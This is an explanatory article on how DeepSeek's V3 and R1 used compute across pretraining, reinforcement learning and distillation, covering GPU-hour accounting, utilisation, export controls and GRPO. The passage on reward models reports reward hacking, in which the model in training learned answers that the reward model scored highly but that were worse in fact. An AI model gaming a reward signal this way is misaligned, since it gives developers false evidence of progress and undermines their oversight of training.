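# How DeepSeek split its compute between pretraining, reinforcement learning and distillation for V3 and R1

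## The models, the training stages and the units of compute

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had bought thousands of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most large AI models run) and spun DeepSeek off in 2023. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when it released its R1 model. In *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) judged R1's results comparable to those of OpenAI's o1, which had been announced in September 2024. Newspapers linked R1 to a training cost of about $6 million, but that figure was for V3, an earlier DeepSeek model. People then argued over whether DeepSeek, working under US chip export controls, had shown that large amounts of computing power no longer mattered much.

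Outsiders can check a good deal of that argument, because DeepSeek publishes its models' trained parameters and, for several of them, the GPU time behind them. The models that matter here are these:

- V2, May 2024: a language model with 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion work on any one token. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which these models process text.)
- V3, December 2024: 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active per token.
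- R1-Zero and R1, January 2025: two reasoning models, meaning models that write out long working before they answer. DeepSeek made both by training V3's base model further.
- V3.2, December 2025: a descendant of V3 with a cheaper attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones.
- V4, April 2026 in preview and July to August in full: according to DeepSeek (2026), the larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters with 49 billion active, and V4-Flash has 285 billion with 13 billion active.

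All of them are mixture-of-experts models. Most of the parameters sit in parallel blocks, called "experts", and a routing function sends each token through only a few. V3 uses eight of the 256 experts in a layer for each token, plus one that all tokens share. The compute needed for training therefore depends far more on the number of active parameters than on the total. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's own paper on its hardware, puts V3's training at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 405B, which has fewer parameters in total but uses all of them for every token.

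### What each training stage consumes

In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token at every position in a document, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more likely. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but is an unreliable assistant. DeepSeek then extended the length of text V3 can handle at once, first to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000, and it lists this step separately in its compute accounts.

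Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses much the same arithmetic as pretraining on a far smaller set of examples, each pairing a question with an answer chosen for the model to imitate. Producing those answers can take more compute than training on them. R1 went through SFT twice, first at the start on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and again midway through training on a mixture of reasoning and ordinary writing tasks.

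Reinforcement learning (RL) needs questions and a way to score answers, and the model supplies the answers itself. In the recipe for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek set out in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model writes 16 separate answers to each question. A program scores them by fixed rules: it compares a mathematical result with the known one, or runs submitted code against test cases. (It also gives credit for the right format, which the example below ignores.) The algorithm then measures each answer against the others in its group:

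A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Here r_i is the score of answer i, and A_i, the "advantage", sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer. If four of the 16 answers are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, their scores are identical and the model learns nothing from the question, although generating the answers took just as much compute. This kind of RL therefore depends on a base model that already succeeds some of the time, and spending less compute on pretraining can lead to wasted compute in RL.

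Most of the time in RL is spent generating text. In pretraining, the whole document is already available, so a chip can work on thousands of positions at once. In RL, the model has to generate an answer one token at a time, and each token needs a pass through the model that cannot start until the previous one has finished. During these passes, a chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory, which leaves its arithmetic units partly idle. Zhao and colleagues calculate that V3, running on chips connected by a network like DeepSeek's, could generate a single answer at no more than about 67 tokens per second, before any speed-up from drafting several tokens together. DeepSeek limited R1-Zero's answers to 32,768 tokens at first and later to 65,536. At 67 tokens per second, an answer of 32,768 tokens takes about eight minutes.

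Generating many answers in parallel helps, but the slow ones still cause delays. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers in a batch, shuffled them and used them for 16 updates of the model, which could not start until the batch was finished. Zhao and colleagues call generation speed "a critical bottleneck" in RL, but do not give its share of the time. Producing a token takes roughly a third of the operations that training on it takes, but generation still takes a lot of time because it uses the chips inefficiently.

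In distillation, a teacher model answers a large set of questions and a student model, often a smaller one, goes through SFT on those answers. The student's training compute includes processing the answers, but the compute used to create the teacher may be counted in another budget, or in another company's. DeepSeek used distillation to turn existing small models into reasoning models, with 800,000 samples by Patel and colleagues' count. It also trained the finished V3 on outputs from an internal model of the R1 series, a month before R1's public release. Because R1 itself starts from V3's base model, each family contributed to the other, and how to divide the compute between V3 and R1 is partly a bookkeeping choice.

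### GPU hours, FLOP and utilisation

DeepSeek reports its training in GPU hours: one chip in use for one hour. The unit is easy to turn into money, since chips rent by the hour, but an hour on a fast chip buys more training than an hour on a slow one. To compare runs on different hardware, researchers count FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves, connects the two:

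FLOP = GPU hours × 3,600 seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

The Nvidia H800 chips used to train V3 have a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Zhao and colleagues report 385 trillion in V3's training, a utilisation of 39%. One GPU hour at that speed is 3,600 × 385 trillion, or about 1.39 × 10^18 FLOP. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each trillion tokens of pretraining took 180,000 GPU hours, which is 3.7 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips. That comes to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens, or 250 billion per token, which matches the per-token figure above. The match is limited evidence for that figure, because the speed of 385 trillion was presumably calculated from it, but it shows that the GPU hours in one paper are consistent with the throughput in the other.

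The utilisation figure for a training run depends on which operations are counted and which peak speed they are compared with. For the same run, Zhao and colleagues also give 432 trillion operations per second, or 44%, counting the half of the attention calculation that covers later tokens, which a model of this type does not need. Both percentages are measured against the chip's 16-bit peak. V3 did most of its heavy arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which the chip can in theory process twice as fast, so utilisation would be much lower if measured against the 8-bit peak.

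### The H800 and the export rules of 2022 and 2023

The H800 exists because of US export controls. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to require a licence to export advanced chips to China, with a presumption that it would refuse most applications (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2022). The rule covered only chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips (Reuters, *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*). The threshold for the links was 600 gigabytes per second (Covington, 2022).

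The H800 is a version of Nvidia's flagship H100 that was legal to sell in China at the time. It has the same computing power as the H100 except on 64-bit numbers, which matter for scientific simulation but hardly at all for training language models. Its links to other chips in the same server are slower, at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, according to Zhao and colleagues.

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau announced a new version of the rule, which covered the H800. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Bureau dropped link speed from the test, the parameter around which Nvidia had designed its China chips. A chip was now restricted on computing power alone if its score reached 4,800. The score is trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each number, so an H800 reaches 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation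 of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that chips outside the old rule could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported that the government told Nvidia on 23 October to apply it to the H800 and several other chips at once.

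The ban stopped new sales but didn't affect chips already in China. DeepSeek released V3 fourteen months later, after training it on 2,048 H800s, and Patel and colleagues regard this lag in the controls as the main explanation for its having so large a cluster. The controls still had some effect. DeepSeek had designed a network that could in principle connect 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited the actual number to just over two thousand.

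An H800 and an H100 deliver the same FLOP per hour at equal utilisation, so they count equally in compute calculations. The H800's slower links make equal utilisation harder to reach. DeepSeek's engineers worked around them by avoiding a common method of splitting each layer's calculations across chips, limiting each token to experts on at most four servers, and setting aside 20 of each chip's processing units just to move data. The slower links therefore required extra engineering and left less of each GPU hour for calculation, and a comparison of peak speeds doesn't include either effect.

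### The question, and three quantities behind it

If a leader has ten times the compute of a follower, how much of that gap can the follower close by choosing how to allocate its own compute?

An invented example shows why the answer need not be "none". The leader has 100 units of compute and spends 60 on pretraining, 2 on RL and the rest on experiments. The follower has 10 units and spends 6 on pretraining, 2 on RL and 2 on experiments. The leader has ten times as much compute overall and spends ten times as much on pretraining, but both spend the same amount on RL. If RL produces the newest and most visible abilities, the follower will look level with the leader on those abilities. If the leader then raises its RL to 30 units, the follower can't match that even by spending all 10 of its units on RL.

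Patel and colleagues' account of R1 is roughly that training for reasoning was new and early gains came easily, and they expected followers to lag further behind leaders once everyone scaled the method up. DeepSeek's results make the first two claims plausible, since RL alone raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. But a follower can also close a gap with better algorithms, methods that others have published or a stronger model's outputs, and none of these involves dividing compute differently between pretraining and RL.

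"Ten times the compute" is also ambiguous, and much of the public debate about DeepSeek went wrong at this point by mixing three quantities.

The $5.576 million figure for V3 is the cost of the final run, the training that produced the released model. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, which remove or swap one component to see what it contributes.

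R&D compute also includes those experiments, failed attempts, data generation and unreleased models, none of which the $5.576 million covers. For example, before committing V3 to 8-bit arithmetic, DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller models, training each for about a trillion tokens.

The number of chips owned is a count at one moment, whereas the other two quantities measure use over a period. One chip running all year supplies 8,760 GPU hours, so V3's cluster of 2,048 could supply about 18 million. The final run took 2.8 million, or 57 days of the cluster's time. The rest of the year was free for experiments, later models or serving users. DeepSeek had other chips too. Patel and colleagues believe there were around 50,000 of the H100's generation, shared with High-Flyer, which also uses them for trading.

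Each of the three gives a valid ratio between two companies as long as both figures measure the same quantity. Dividing a large US company's annual spending on data centres by the cost of V3's final run gives a ratio in the thousands, but this compares years of capacity for every purpose with two months' rent on one cluster.

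## Counting the pretraining compute of V3

V3's final run is easier to check than DeepSeek's R&D compute or its stock of chips, because DeepSeek published the run's GPU hours stage by stage. These are the figures in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*:

| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost at an assumed $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the context length | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
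| Post-training (SFT and RL) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pretraining makes up 96% of the total GPU hours. Post-training took 5,000 GPU hours, or about two and a half hours on the full cluster, but that figure excludes the compute used for the R1-type model whose answers V3 was trained on. DeepSeek describes its totals as "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments".

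The pretraining figure of 2,664,000 GPU hours appears to be calculated rather than measured, since it is exactly 14.8 trillion tokens multiplied by 180,000 hours per trillion. Zhao and colleagues give the cluster's speed more precisely, as 272.8 billion tokens a day, which works out at 180,200 hours per trillion, so the rounding makes little difference.

### Six operations per parameter per token

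Researchers usually estimate pretraining compute with a simple rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

When the model makes a prediction, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working backwards from the error takes about four more, because the training algorithm has to calculate both how to change each parameter and what error to pass back to the layer before. For V3 the steps are:

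- 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- 2,664,000 GPU hours × 3,600 ≈ 9.6 × 10^9 GPU seconds
- 3.3 × 10^24 ÷ 9.6 × 10^9 ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip

That is about 343 trillion operations per second, or 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, did the same calculation in January 2025 and got 23%. It used the same operations and hours but a different peak, because it assumed that DeepSeek had the PCIe version of the H800, a plug-in card with a peak of about 1,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. In May 2025 Zhao and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek uses the faster SXM version, a module that sits directly on the server's board. Its 8-bit peak is twice 989 trillion, so Epoch AI's method would give a utilisation of 17%.

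The rule of six also misses something. It counts the work done with the model's parameters but leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which grow with the length of the text. The V3 report contains enough detail to estimate it. V3 has 61 layers with 128 attention heads each. For every earlier token, a head multiplies 192 pairs of numbers to judge how relevant that token is and another 128 to bring its information forward. In a text of 4,096 tokens, the length DeepSeek used in pretraining, a token has about 2,048 others before it on average. Counting two operations per pair, and three times as much for the forward and backward passes together, attention adds roughly 31 billion operations per token:

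2 × (192 + 128) × 128 heads × 61 layers × 2,048 tokens × 3 ≈ 31 billion

Adding this to the 222 billion FLOP per token from the rule of six gives 253 billion, close to the 250 billion that Zhao and colleagues report. About 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore a better total for V3's pretraining than the commonly used 3.3 × 10^24, which is some 11% lower. The difference hardly matters when comparing V3 with a model ten times as large, but it does matter when calculating utilisation.

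The utilisation of this one run thus depends on which operations an analyst counts and which peak goes underneath:

| Operations counted | Trillion per second per chip | SXM, 16-bit peak | SXM, 8-bit peak | PCIe, 16-bit peak | PCIe, 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only (rule of six) | 343 | 35% | 17% | 46% | 23% |
| Plus attention to earlier tokens | 385 | 39% | 19% | 51% | 26% |
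| Plus attention to later tokens, which the model does not need | 432 | 44% | 22% | 58% | 29% |

DeepSeek's figures, 39% and 44%, are in the column for SXM modules at the 16-bit peak. The values in the table range from 17% to 58% for the same GPU hours. Someone who used the PCIe card's 16-bit peak and the highest count of operations would get 58% and might reasonably suspect that DeepSeek had left out some hours, but that suspicion would come from using the wrong card.

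The timings in DeepSeek's two papers also fit together. According to the V3 report, each update of the model used 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens for nearly the whole run, or 62.91 million tokens. Zhao and colleagues timed an update at 19.926 seconds. That allows 4,336 updates a day, or 272.8 billion tokens, which is exactly the daily figure in their paper. This agreement rules out carelessly invented numbers, but all of them come from DeepSeek, which could have made false numbers consistent.

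A similar but rougher check supports the context-extension row. DeepSeek ran 1,000 updates on texts of 32,000 tokens and another 1,000 on texts of 128,000, about 126 billion tokens altogether. That is less than 1% of the pretraining data, yet it took more than 4% of the hours because of attention. In the longest texts, a token has about 65,000 others before it on average. The calculation above gives roughly 470 billion operations per token in the first phase and 1,200 billion in the second. Spread over 119,000 GPU hours, the total comes to about 245 trillion operations per second per chip. That is slower than pretraining but seems reasonable for such long texts.

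### Whether the run itself was underreported

V3's performance surprised people because they expected it to need far more hardware. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, wrote that this level of capability is "supposed to require clusters of closer to 16K GPUs". In its January 2025 article *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less*, the trade publication The Next Platform was "very skeptical" that DeepSeek had trained V3 from scratch on 2,048 chips, and found the claim hard to accept until someone else repeated the task.

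Part of this doubt comes from confusing the size of a cluster with the total amount of computing. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips took eight weeks to complete V3's 2.8 million GPU hours, and 16,384 chips would finish in a week if the work divided perfectly. Large developers build large clusters partly to get results sooner, so a small cluster isn't evidence that the total computing was small or large.

The more serious doubt is whether DeepSeek reported the hours accurately, since it had a motive to report a low number. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out that a Chinese company under chip export controls will naturally want to show that it can do more with less. To understate the hours, DeepSeek would have had to misstate the operations per token, the speed of its chips or the number of tokens.

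Outsiders can check the operations per token because DeepSeek released the model. Epoch AI calculated from its configuration file that the routed experts hold 653 billion parameters, with 256 experts in each of 58 layers and about 44 million parameters per expert. Each token passes through nine experts per layer, including the shared one, and these hold 23 billion parameters in total. The attention mechanism and the remaining parts bring the parameters active for each token to 37 billion.

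The best outside evidence on V3's training speed is Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which reports a run of V3's architecture on 1,024 H100s with 8-bit arithmetic. Each chip processed 1,412 tokens per second. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.9 million GPU hours, compared with DeepSeek's 2.66 million. DeepSeek's H800s therefore processed about 1,540 tokens per second each, some 9% more than Nvidia's H100s, even though the H800 has slower links between chips.

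It is a little surprising that DeepSeek beat the manufacturer, but it isn't suspicious. DeepSeek tuned its code to one model and one cluster, while Nvidia was testing a general framework and calls its results a snapshot that it expects to improve. Unlike a real run, Nvidia's test forced tokens to spread evenly over the experts, which a real router does only approximately. It also used DeepEP, a communication library that DeepSeek had written and released. Nvidia did not train a finished model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its test only partly meets The Next Platform's demand for a repeat. But the test shows that the speed DeepSeek reported is achievable on this class of chip. V3 has since become a standard test for hardware. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists pretraining of the 671-billion-parameter model among the new workloads in the 2026 round, with an Nvidia entry on 8,192 newer GPUs.

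Another check supports DeepSeek less strongly than it appears to, because it contains two errors that nearly cancel. Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, put V3's dimensions into a general formula for language models and got 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU hours, which he called remarkably good agreement. However, he assumed that most of the training used texts of 32,000 tokens, eight times the real length, which inflates the compute for attention. He also counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation instead of the usual two, which lowers the total. With both errors corrected, his formula gives about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, in line with DeepSeek's own figure.

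The remaining figure is the number of training tokens, which DeepSeek puts at 14.8 trillion and nobody outside the company can verify. If V3 had been trained on 30 trillion tokens, the actual compute would be about twice the published figure, and neither the released parameters nor a speed test would reveal it. They also wouldn't reveal any training that was discarded, although DeepSeek states that it never had to return to an earlier version of the model during the run. Epoch AI considers the claimed token count in line with other models of this scale, and Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B.

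V3 scores well above Llama 3 70B despite using about half the compute, 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI attributes the difference to better algorithms, since Llama 3 70B lacks most of V3's architectural improvements, and perhaps to better data. It finds no evidence of underreporting, and instead asks why the run took so many hours when V3 needs so few operations per token. Correcting the PCIe assumption makes the hours harder to explain, because it lowers utilisation relative to the chips' 8-bit peak from 23% to 17%. But the way mixture-of-experts models use their chips explains the low utilisation, and the hours are plausible for this run.

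### Where the savings came from

A design choice can reduce the GPU time a training run needs by cutting the number of operations or the time each one takes. Some of V3's best-known features do little of either during pretraining and help mainly during inference, when the finished model is run.

The mixture of experts greatly reduces the number of operations. Pretraining would take 18 times as many parameter operations if every token used all 671 billion parameters. The saving is smaller when V3 is compared fairly, with a conventional model of equal quality, because a model that used all 671 billion parameters would probably be better than V3. It is still large, since Zhao and colleagues give 394 billion operations per token for a conventional model of only 72 billion parameters, compared with 250 billion for V3. The mixture of experts also reduces the operations needed for inference, although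 whoever runs the model still needs enough memory for all the experts.

Sparsity lowers utilisation. The experts are small, so the chip performs many small matrix multiplications, which it handles less efficiently than a few large ones. In Nvidia's measurements, matrix multiplication takes up about 70% of the running time for Llama 3 405B but less than half for V3. Sorting tokens and sending them to their experts takes about 9% of each layer's running time, even after optimisation. An uneven load would lower utilisation further, since chips whose experts received few tokens would be idle until the others finished. DeepSeek therefore keeps a small adjustable bias for each expert, lowering it after any update in which the expert received too many tokens and raising it when the expert received too few.

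#### 8-bit arithmetic

FP8, the 8-bit number format, leaves the number of operations unchanged but makes many of them faster. It also halves the memory and network traffic for any data that DeepSeek stores or sends in 8 bits instead of 16. But FP8 is less precise than 16-bit formats. V3's version has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits, so it covers a narrow range of sizes in coarse steps. If one value in a large table is far bigger than the rest, scaling the table to fit it pushes the small values towards zero.

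DeepSeek's remedy was to scale small groups of numbers separately, using groups of 128 values for the data flowing through the model and blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters. A second problem was that when an H800 chip adds up products of 8-bit numbers, it keeps only about 14 bits of the running sum. In one of DeepSeek's tests with 4,096 products per sum, the error reached nearly 2%. V3's training code therefore moves the partial sum into a 32-bit register after every 128 products. Sensitive parts of the model, including attention itself and the router, stay in higher precision. In DeepSeek's trials on smaller models, the training loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.25% of its value under 16-bit training.

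The gain falls well short of the theoretical doubling in speed, since only part of the work is in 8 bits and the chip also spends time on things other than arithmetic. Nvidia tested V3 in both formats on its newer GB200 chips and measured 4,020 tokens per second per chip with 8 bits and 3,298 with 16, a gain of 22%. If the H800 gained as much, V3's pretraining would have taken about 3.25 million hours in 16-bit arithmetic, and FP8 saved nearly 600,000 hours, or $1.2 million at DeepSeek's price. The actual saving could be smaller, because the H800 needs extra steps for scaling and summing that newer chips handle in hardware, or larger, because its limited memory makes it more useful to store numbers in 8 bits.

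#### Hiding the communication

DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so most tokens had to move between chips to reach them. Epoch AI estimated that, without any optimizations, sending every token to eight experts in each of 58 layers, in 16-bit numbers, would mean moving about 10^20 bytes over the whole run. At 50 gigabytes per second for each of 2,048 chips, that would take more than 11 days. This figure covers only sending tokens to the experts in the forward pass. With the return trip and the backward pass added, communication alone could have taken longer than the run's 55 days.

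DeepSeek first reduced the traffic. Each token goes to at most four servers and crosses the main network once for each, then faster links inside the server pass it to the right chips. This at least halves the traffic in Epoch AI's estimate when the eight experts would otherwise be on eight different servers. Sending the outward data in 8 bits halves it again, and together the two measures cut 11 days to about three. The returning data stays at 16 bits to preserve precision.

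DeepSeek writes that the remaining communication would still have taken about as long as computation. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, runs the two at the same time. The cluster works as a pipeline in which 16 groups of chips each hold a slice of the model's layers. DualPipe feeds in batches from both ends and pairs a forward pass on one batch with a backward pass on another, so a chip can calculate for one while data for the other is on its way.

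The method has its own overheads. Each chip reserves 20 of its 132 processing units, or 15%, for moving data. The pipeline also has to fill and drain at every update, which leaves chips idle for 2.06 of the 19.9 seconds, or about 10%, by Zhao and colleagues' timings. But Nvidia found that, without optimisation, this kind of communication can take up to 60% of V3's training time. Overlapping therefore saved many GPU hours, though it did not reduce the number of FLOPs. It mostly offset communication delays that came partly from the mixture of experts and partly from the slow links that export controls had imposed on the H800.

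#### Savings that come after pretraining

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) reduces the memory V3 needs when it generates text. A model generating text stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token, called keys and values, to avoid recalculating them. With 128 heads and no compression, V3 would need about 4 megabytes per token. For each layer, MLA instead stores a compressed summary of 512 numbers, plus 64 for the token's position, and rebuilds what it needs from them. Over 61 layers at two bytes per number, this comes to 70 kilobytes per token. For a conversation of 128,000 tokens, the total falls from over 500 gigabytes to about nine, which fits easily on one 80-gigabyte chip.

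Pretraining doesn't need a key-value cache, because the model processes the whole text at once. MLA does reduce memory use somewhat during training, and it gave better results than rival methods in DeepSeek's earlier experiments on V2, though Epoch AI is unsure how far to trust those results. But MLA helps most when the model generates text. Generation is the slow part of RL, so MLA helped R1's training more directly than V3's. It also adds arithmetic during generation. Epoch AI estimates that attention then requires as much arithmetic as the parameters at about 5,000 tokens of context, compared with about 50,000 for Llama 3 70B.

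Multi-token prediction slightly increases the compute needed for pretraining. DeepSeek trained V3 to predict the next token and the one after it, which requires one additional layer during training, and found that this improved the model. When V3 generates text, the extra layer can draft a second token for the main model to check. Zhao and colleagues report that 80% to 90% of these drafts are accepted, making generation 1.8 times as fast.

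### How readers get the count wrong

The most damaging mistake in the FLOP calculation is to use V3's 671 billion total parameters instead of its 37 billion active ones. This gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 6,200 trillion operations per second per chip when divided by the published GPU seconds. That is more than three times the H800's 8-bit peak, so anyone who made this mistake would wrongly conclude that DeepSeek had lied about its GPU hours.

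The dollar figure for V3 is 2.788 million GPU hours multiplied by an assumed price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek never claimed to have spent that sum, although Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* refers to the $6 million or so that it "spent" on the base model. The Next Platform said it had no idea whether $2 was the going rate in China. Press assumes a capital cost of $10,000 per GPU per year, or $1.14 an hour, which would put the same hours at $3.2 million before most running costs. GPU hours are a better basis for comparing V3 with other models because they are measured, or nearly so, while the hourly price is a convention.

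The published $5.576 million for V3 would not cover buying the cluster. Interconnects gives $30,000 as the market price of one H100. At that price, 2,048 chips cost about $61 million, and $5.576 million buys 186. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the network alone for a cluster of that size costs about $9 million. A buyer would have to rent out a $30,000 chip at $2 an hour around the clock for 21 months to recover its price. But DeepSeek still had the cluster after V3's 57 days of training, so charging the full purchase to V3 would overstate the model's cost.

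Finally, many readers mistook the cost of the run for the cost of developing V3, although DeepSeek had explicitly excluded other development costs. Willison wrote that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million. This is true for someone who already has V3's design, data and training code, which DeepSeek had to develop first, and who rents the chips at the price DeepSeek assumed.

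## Counting the reinforcement-learning compute of R1-Zero and R1

R1-Zero and R1 both start from V3's base model, so their compute comes on top of the 2.8 million GPU hours that DeepSeek counted for V3. DeepSeek gave no GPU hours for either model when it released them in January 2025. That September, it reported 147,000 for everything from R1-Zero to the finished R1. The comparison with V3 depends heavily on the unit. R1-Zero's RL took 3.6% as many GPU hours as V3's whole training, but probably no more than 0.5% as many FLOP as V3's pretraining.

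### How GRPO works

DeepSeek trained both models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it had already used for V2 and V3, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. R1-Zero generated a group of 16 answers to each question, and each answer's advantage was its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. One round covered 512 questions. DeepSeek split the resulting 8,192 answers into 16 batches of 512 and updated the model once on each batch before the next round began.

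The formula gives most weight to rare outcomes because it divides by the standard deviation. If one answer in 16 is right, it gets an advantage of about +3.9 and the wrong ones get −0.26 each. If 15 are right, the single wrong answer gets −3.9. The division may not matter much, though. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of this step, including one without the division, and found similar performance.

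The model learns nothing from a question when all 16 answers get the same score. To avoid training on such answers, *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) collects answers with non-zero advantages in a buffer and updates the model only when the buffer is full. This saves training compute, but the useless answers still have to be generated.

By the sixteenth update the model has changed, while the answers still come from the version before the first update. GRPO corrects for this with a ratio, ρ: the probability that the current model gives a token, divided by the probability that the older version gave it. For each token, training tries to increase this quantity:

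min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × penalty

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so making a token in a good answer more likely stops improving the training objective once its probability has risen by a factor of 1 + ε. In R1's first RL stage, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which allows an elevenfold increase. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a lower ε can discard the learning signal from many tokens, while a higher one can make training unstable. The penalty grows as the model diverges from a reference copy of itself. Its weight β was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

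#### Doing without a value model

GRPO simplifies the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses a value model to compute advantages. The value model is a second network, usually about as large as the one being trained, that predicts the final score of a half-written answer. Per active parameter, each token takes about two operations to generate, two more for the reference copy to process, and six to train on. A value model of the same size would add another six to eight, plus the memory to hold and train it. GRPO instead uses the group's average score, which takes almost no compute.

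The value model's task is also difficult when answers are long. A reasoning model may later correct what it wrote early on, so the final score is hard to predict from half an answer. GRPO's drawback is that it gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whether the token belongs to the decisive step or to a detour.

DeepSeek's comparison suggests that GRPO takes less compute than PPO but doesn't perform much better. DeepSeek used both algorithms to train a small model, with 2.4 billion active parameters, on mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse with one of its settings at the usual default, but nearly matched GRPO once DeepSeek tuned that setting. Tuning requires extra runs, though, and these use a lot of compute on a model with 671 billion parameters.

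PPO and GRPO also treat answer length differently. PPO usually subtracts its drift penalty from the reward at every token, which in effect penalises long answers. GRPO keeps the penalty separate from the reward, so R1-Zero's answers could grow longer during training, and each step used more compute as they did.

#### Scoring by rule

DeepSeek scored R1-Zero's answers entirely with rule-based checks, which use almost no GPU time. Running the model's code against tests can be slow, but DeepSeek scheduled this alongside other work so that it didn't delay the GPUs.

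The usual alternative is a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer. DeepSeek later needed one to train R1 on general writing, and gave it the same architecture as R1. Running it adds about two operations per active parameter for every token it reads. DeepSeek also had to train it on 66,000 pairs of answers, after V3 had judged each pair four times.

Reward hacking further increases the compute that reward models need. Over a long run, the model being trained learns to produce answers that the reward model rates highly but that are not good. DeepSeek observed this with its helpfulness model: the reward kept rising while results on Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, got worse. Retraining the reward model would help, but it takes more compute, which DeepSeek gives as one reason for not using reward models on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek could train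 R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with rule-based rewards, but it limited preference-based rewards to 400 steps in R1.

Rule-based rewards limit the problems a model can be trained on. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, and used only problems whose answer is a number, a formula, a multiple-choice option or a testable program.

### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its working was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore went back to V3's base model and built R1 in four stages:

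1. Cold-start SFT. R1-Zero answered several thousand questions. DeepSeek kept the correct and readable answers, used V3 and human annotators to clean them up, and fine-tuned the base model on them.
2. First RL stage. DeepSeek applied GRPO to reasoning questions with much the same settings as for R1-Zero, plus a reward for keeping to one language.
3. SFT on filtered answers. The model from the first RL stage wrote several answers to each question and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. With general writing examples added, this gave about 800,000 samples, on which DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model afresh.
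4. Second RL stage. This lasted 1,700 steps and mixed reasoning questions with general ones, for which the reward models supplied the scores.

DeepSeek tested the model after every stage. In the table, AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers the model's answers over a reference model's, so the score depends more on writing than on reasoning.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
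|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Base model, then RL | 77.9% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| R1-Dev1 | Base model, then cold-start SFT | 59.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| R1-Dev2 | R1-Dev1, then first RL stage | 74.0% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| R1-Dev3 | Base model, then SFT on 800,000 samples | 78.1% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
| R1 | R1-Dev3, then second RL stage | 79.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

The cold-start model scored 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. The first RL stage recovered 15 of those points. In the last stage, AlpacaEval improved the most. DeepSeek calls the gains in code and mathematics there marginal, although a 283-point increase in Codeforces rating seems larger than that.

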